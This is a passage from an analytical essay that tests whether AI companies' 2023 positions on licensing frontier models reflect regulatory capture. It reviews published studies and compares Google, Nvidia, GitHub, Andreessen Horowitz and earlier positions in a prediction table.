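Beliefs can also come before the business. Someone who thinks powerful models are dangerous is more likely to join Anthropic than Hugging Face, and will probably want to keep the weights private. Someone who thinks science depends on sharing may prefer to work on open models. The company's business then matches its policy because both follow from what its founders and staff believe. The table would look the same in this case as it would if the capture reading were correct.

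Market position might still affect beliefs more subtly. An employee who spends years on safety tests may come to think that tests are the answer, and one whose colleagues publish everything may get used to the risk. Neither would be lying to Congress. Separating these explanations would require companies whose interests and previous beliefs favored different policies.

### What researchers have found about capture in AI policy

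Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 anonymous interviews with people who followed AI policy closely. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank employees. The team did not contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and two team members independently coded the transcripts.

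Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted the usual account. One said that developers were not yet trying to use regulation to protect themselves from competitors because they had not successfully commercialized their products. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

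A former congressional staff member gave an account closer to Salop and Scheffman's, suggesting that large companies might want the law to require what they already did, so that they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up. The interviewee was speaking of large companies in general, but the account could apply to Microsoft and Anthropic, which already did much of the testing they asked Congress to require.

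Some of the experts' concerns apply better to IBM's position than to Microsoft's. Three experts said companies had promoted rules for individual uses of AI instead of direct regulation of general-purpose systems. One worried about rules that would shift requirements from developers to deployers. IBM's precision regulation could therefore be a result of capture as easily as licensing could, depending on which would better protect the public.

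Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Advocacy came up in 13 and influence through academia in 10. These counts are slightly weaker evidence because the interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which mattered. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some companies' accusations of capture were sincere, citing LeCun and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face among their examples.

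In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for agenda-setting in the Senate by analyzing six hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those where Altman, Montgomery, Amodei and Brad Smith testified. She sorted the testimony into themes and found that industry witnesses presented AI as hugely beneficial, inevitable and tied to American values. Senators often repeated these ideas with fewer qualifications.

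Leach treated Altman's wish to spare small companies and open-source models as an appeal to American ideals of small business. Under Stigler's theory, the same words would be a political concession, and a reader could also take them as a sensible limit on a costly rule. Leach's method shows which ideas spread from witnesses to senators, but it cannot show why a witness held them. Her themes also fit Amodei poorly, since he told the same subcommittee that a slowdown might be necessary.

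In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to ignoring existing laws, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. The most common justification, in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came next, at 15 percent.

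Both are arguments against regulation, so these results resemble what the interviewed experts feared. We can learn little about licensing from them, because the list has no separate entry for companies that ask for strict rules to exclude competitors, and the Reuters articles begin after the main Senate hearings. The coding also took a lot of interpretation. Two people read each article, and their independent choices of mechanisms matched exactly for only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

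Companies might also influence regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using language models to find and classify the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests for views and proposed rules on AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and law. This gives little support to the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. The study does not cover private meetings, which require no written submissions.

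What companies say in those meetings would be better evidence of motive. A company that wanted a license as a barrier to competitors should ask for it at least as firmly in private as in public. Wei and colleagues, citing news reports, wrote that many companies that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a review of public information about the companies' lobbying, gives the same impression. If companies behaved this way in 2023, some of their public calls for regulation may have been meant to win trust, not to get a law passed. That motive is self-interested, but it is not the one the capture reading claims.

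## Other companies and earlier positions as further tests

Comparing the five companies whose disagreement raised the question can prove little. Companies outside that group are a fairer test because nobody chose the attributes to fit them. Positions that companies took before the market existed also help, because companies could not have chosen them to suit their place in it.

### Google

In 2023 Google trained frontier models, rented out computing power and kept its best language models on its own servers. This gave it nearly every business reason to support licensing, so the capture reading predicts that Google would call for licensing.

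Google didn't ask for licensing. On May 19, 2023, six days before Microsoft published its blueprint, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced the company's white paper in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023). The white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that existing regulators explain how their current powers apply to AI and report regularly on what they lacked the capacity to do. New duties would apply only to high-risk systems, which Google defined as those intended for applications that could significantly harm people or property, or cut people off from essential services.

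A company with such a system would have to document its known risks, have experts assess it and disclose the results, with some protection for trade secrets. The experts could be the company's own employees. Penalties would be proportionate, and companies would get a reasonable chance to fix problems.

This is close to IBM's precision regulation and leaves the same gap for general-purpose models. Google did acknowledge one drawback of regulating by use, warning that rules for the riskiest applications could discourage innovation where AI might do the most good.

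Google took the same position in June, when it answered the NTIA's request for comments. The request covered regulatory requirements "such as audits or licensing", according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy*, so Google could have supported a license in its answer. Instead it proposed a "hub-and-spoke approach", in which a central agency such as NIST would advise each industry's regulators and there would be no "Department of AI", according to a CNBC story reposted by Newsio (2023). Google objected that a new agency would write "upstream rules", meaning rules for the technology itself, that could not be adapted to the many settings in which people use AI. Walker said each sector needed regulators who understood its "unique nuances", OnMSFT reported.

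Other developers answered the same request by the same deadline, so their answers are easier to compare than speeches at different hearings. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability* summarizes four of them. Microsoft repeated its call for licensing, OpenAI suggested that future models with significant risks might need registration and licensing, and Anthropic asked for mandatory tests. Only Google favored relying mainly on existing regulators, although it competed in the same market.

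Walker was less firm in an interview with the Washington Post. He was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would oversee the licensing of large language models, but he wanted the government to look at the technology "more holistically" and thought NIST was well placed to lead. This is at best weak support for licensing, and a company that wanted licensing to keep out competitors would have asked for it in its formal comment. Google's position is therefore evidence against the capture reading.

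Google may have had selfish reasons for its position. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'* pointed out that NIST lacked enforcement authority, so Google may have preferred NIST because it was weak. Google was also trying to catch up with ChatGPT that spring, and a slow approval process could have protected OpenAI's lead. Either may be true, but the capture reading predicts that a company in Google's position will want a barrier to entry. If a preference for weak regulation also fits that reading, no answer from Google could have counted against it.

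In March 2024, Axios (2024) grouped Google with Meta as companies that promoted more open systems. That description fits Google better in 2024 than in 2023. Google published its Gemma models in February 2024, but in the spring of 2023 customers could use its strongest language model, PaLM 2, only through Google's services.

### Nvidia

Nvidia sold chips to companies on both sides of the dispute. A license for AI models would not have hurt rival chipmakers more than Nvidia, so on the capture reading Nvidia had no reason to ask for one. A license that discouraged start-ups from training models might have cost Nvidia some sales, but the large cloud companies that stood to gain from licensing were also important customers. At most, one can predict that Nvidia would accept rules on applications of AI and resist rules on training or chip sales.

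William Dally, the company's chief scientist, took roughly this position before the Senate on September 12, 2023. In *Testimony of Bill Dally* (2023), he pointed out that people already need licenses to drive, fly, practice medicine or run a bank, and wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should" need them too. In his opening statement at the hearing, he said they "could" need them "when necessary", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. In both versions, the license would cover a service, such as medical advice, but not the model behind it.

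Dally did see a special problem with frontier models, which he defined as gigantic future models far beyond anything available. This excluded ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Llama, whose abilities he considered well understood. He warned that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are hard to detect, and said developers must not release them before they are safe, but he did not propose that a government check this. He wrote that the thousands of start-ups working on foundation models "can and should be regulated as any other business".

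Senator Ossoff asked Dally how Congress should decide which models needed a license for deployment. Dally said it depended on the application. A model that chooses a medical procedure could lead to a patient's death, he said, while one that controls a building's temperature might only waste some power. He also wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to deploy models without "huge barriers".

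The most convenient claim for Nvidia was that no country or company controlled a "chokepoint" in AI development. Dario Amodei's plan to secure the supply chain assumed the opposite, and in 2023 Nvidia made most of the chips that developers used for training. Dally argued that foreign customers who could not buy American chips would buy others, which would become the new standard as software engineers wrote programs for them. That could happen over several years, but the possibility does not show that customers had equally good alternatives in 2023. By Dally's own account, more than 4 million developers already used Nvidia's platform.

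His argument was mainly about export controls. His testimony on licensing suits Nvidia's business, but so would several other positions, including saying nothing, so it is unclear whether Nvidia's business interests explain it.

### GitHub and its owner

Microsoft has owned GitHub, a website where programmers share code, since 2018. GitHub hosted open projects, as Hugging Face did, so it had a similar business reason to oppose a license that made publishing harder, but it also had a reason to support such a license because it was part of Microsoft.

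In July 2023 GitHub joined Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and three other organizations in publishing *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The European Parliament had just proposed duties for the developers of all foundation models. The signers wrote that several hundred open models met the Parliament's definition, and that volunteers could not carry out some of the duties. For example, developers would have to keep a model's documentation for ten years, but many open projects have no formal organization to do this. EleutherAI itself was only a group of volunteers for about its first three years. The signers also objected to requiring a quality management system, which would need staff who knew the law, and to a rule that might force developers to hire outside auditors.

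They did not ask for a complete exemption. Under their proposal, every foundation model put into service would have to meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. The remaining duties would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold, which a European AI Office would set and periodically review.

This does not contradict Microsoft's call for licensing, because it mostly concerns a different question. The European proposal did not require a government license for foundation models, and the signers did not discuss one. Microsoft wanted to require licenses only for a small number of highly capable models. The signers also wanted to spare small projects the heaviest duties, so a volunteer group with a modest model would have avoided them under either plan.

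The two positions do conflict over a powerful open model. The signers objected to rules that required developers to control the whole chain of development and use, and Microsoft's monitoring condition assumed something close to that. In *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (2023), GitHub's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley, approved of a Parliament provision that put the burden of compliance on companies that build open components into their applications. Brad Smith told the Senate that the developer of a model should get the license before another company could use the model. But McKinley was discussing open-source components in general. Neither she nor the joint paper addressed whether Meta should need permission to publish a model as capable as GPT-4, which is the question that would have divided GitHub from its owner, Microsoft.

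Microsoft asked for strict rules in Washington, while its subsidiary GitHub asked for exemptions in Brussels. The dates make it less likely that this was a deliberate plan. GitHub wrote in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* that it had represented open-source developers in the European negotiations since 2021, two years before Microsoft proposed licenses. GitHub is another unclear case, and it wouldn't be an independent test anyway because Microsoft owns it.

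### Andreessen Horowitz, Amazon and Stability AI

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, many of which would suffer from a barrier to entry. It also owned shares in OpenAI, which might have gained from one, but on balance the capture reading predicts that the firm would oppose licensing.

Its co-founder Marc Andreessen did so in June 2023, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He accused some AI executives of wanting a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open source. He thought large companies and start-ups should both be free to build AI as fast as they could. The prediction is correct, but it was easy to make because Andreessen also dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity. Someone who dismisses that risk has little reason to want licenses, whatever he invests in.

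If business interests explain the companies' positions, Amazon should have favored a license because it rented out computing power and backed Anthropic, while Stability AI should have opposed one because it published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Amazon supported the White House's voluntary commitments in July, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety* (2023) noted, and Stability AI joined in September along with Nvidia and IBM. The count below leaves out both Amazon and Stability AI, because companies on both sides of the licensing dispute supported the commitments, and we can't infer a company's view of licensing from its support.

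### Positions from before the generative AI market

Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. Few companies were in this market before 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3. A company that already held its 2023 position before 2020 cannot have chosen it to gain an advantage in generative AI.

In July 2018 Brad Smith called on the US government to regulate facial recognition, a technology that Microsoft sold. He proposed specific laws that December. Sellers would have to explain what their systems could and could not do, and let outsiders test them for accuracy and bias. Organizations would have to tell the public when they used the technology, and make sure that trained people reviewed important decisions. Police would need a court order to use it to track a particular person through public places, except in emergencies.

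Microsoft was asking for regulation of its own products in 2018, before it first invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and so before it had any stake in GPT-4. That counts against the suspicion that the company began to favor regulation only when it had a lead to protect. But Smith's 2018 proposals did not include a license. They were mostly rules for uses, with a testing requirement for sellers, and were closer to what IBM and Google wanted in 2023 than to what Microsoft wanted by then. Microsoft's earlier position therefore explains why it would ask for some law, but its request for a license needs another explanation.

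A change in either Microsoft's interests or the technology could explain the shift in its position. In the intervening years, Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and AI models had become much more general. A facial recognition system does one job, so a law can list the ways people may use it, which is much harder for GPT-4. Because both changes happened in the same period, the dates don't show which one explains the shift.

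Microsoft also had business reasons for its proposals in 2018. It competed with Amazon, which was selling facial recognition to police. Smith argued that without a law, companies would have to choose between social responsibility and market success. Microsoft later said it had refused to sell the technology to a police agency in California. A law that imposed similar restraint on every company would have cost Microsoft little and taken sales from less careful competitors. Salop and Scheffman explained support for costly rules in the same way.

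At the 2023 hearing, Senator Hawley said that Microsoft had released a database of 10 million faces in 2016 without people's consent and had taken three years to withdraw it. By his account, the database was still available when Smith asked for regulation.

IBM published its paper on precision regulation in January 2020, months before GPT-3 came out. It cannot have devised the policy to protect watsonx or its access to Llama 2, because neither existed yet. Its older business could still explain the policy. IBM sold AI and consulting to banks, hospitals and other companies in regulated industries, and in 2018 it had introduced software that checks AI systems for bias. A law requiring those customers to assess their AI systems would have created work for IBM, while most of the legal duties would have fallen on the customers.

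The early date also applies only to IBM's preference for regulating uses of AI, which it held in 2020. The company did not publicly oppose licensing until 2023, and the capture reading could still be right about that later position.

On January 20, 2020, the day before IBM released its paper, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued in the Financial Times that governments should regulate AI and could build on existing rules. He thought the current system for medical devices was a good starting point, but that self-driving cars would need new rules. Google's 2023 hub-and-spoke proposal followed the same sector-by-sector approach.

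Google and IBM had similar policies in 2020 and still had them in 2023, although by then Google was training frontier models and IBM was not. If a company's place in the new market determined its policy, the two companies' policies should have diverged. It seems more likely that both kept the policies they already had. Older business interests might explain why they agreed in 2020, since both sold AI to many industries and already dealt with those industries' regulators. But those interests do not support the claim that companies chose their 2023 positions to suit the generative AI market.

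### The wider count

The table gives the capture reading's prediction for each company and compares it with what the company wanted in 2023.

| Company | Prediction | Position in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Support a license | Asked for one | Hit |
| Anthropic | Not ask for strict approval, since its closest rivals could pass as easily | Asked for compulsory tests | Miss |
| IBM | Its interests pointed both ways | Opposed licensing | Unclear |
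| Meta | Oppose | Preferred rules without government permission | Hit |
| Hugging Face | Oppose | Preferred documentation and rules for uses | Hit |
| Google | Support | Preferred existing regulators | Miss |
| Nvidia | No firm prediction | Wanted licenses for some services | Unclear |
| GitHub | Depends on whether its own interest or Microsoft's counts | Did not address licensing | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Opposed | Hit |

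The capture reading is right about three of the original five companies and wrong about one, with one case unclear. Across all nine companies, it is right about four and wrong about two, with three cases unclear. It is still right more often than wrong, but three of the four companies it gets right disliked a rule that would have hurt them or their investments, which almost any theory of business would predict.

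The capture reading is mainly a claim about the companies that asked for strict rules, but it did poorly at predicting which companies those would be. It predicted that Microsoft and Google would ask for a license, and only Microsoft did. Anthropic asked for something very similar, though the reading identified no reason for it to do so. OpenAI would be another correct prediction, but its models are already counted as Microsoft's.

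Google is also an exception to the neatest pattern among the original five companies, in which those that trained frontier models supported licensing and the others opposed it. With Google and Andreessen Horowitz added and the unclear cases among the newcomers left out, the pattern holds for six companies out of seven. In the coin-toss calculation, seven companies give 2^7, or 128, equally likely results, and 16 of them match the companies' positions with at most one exception, counting matches in either direction. The chance of a fit this good is therefore 16/128, or about 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for the perfect fit among five. With four independent attributes to try, the chance that at least one fits this well is about 41 percent, compared with 23 percent for a perfect fit among the original five.

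The result depends heavily on how Google's position is classified. If Walker's "not opposed" counted as support for licensing, the pattern would hold for all seven companies. The chance that a meaningless attribute would fit all seven is 2/128, or less than 2 percent, and the chance that at least one of four would is about 6 percent. The wider sample would then strengthen the link between training frontier models and supporting a license. But that classification would rest on two words in an interview, and Google asked for something else in a white paper and a formal comment.
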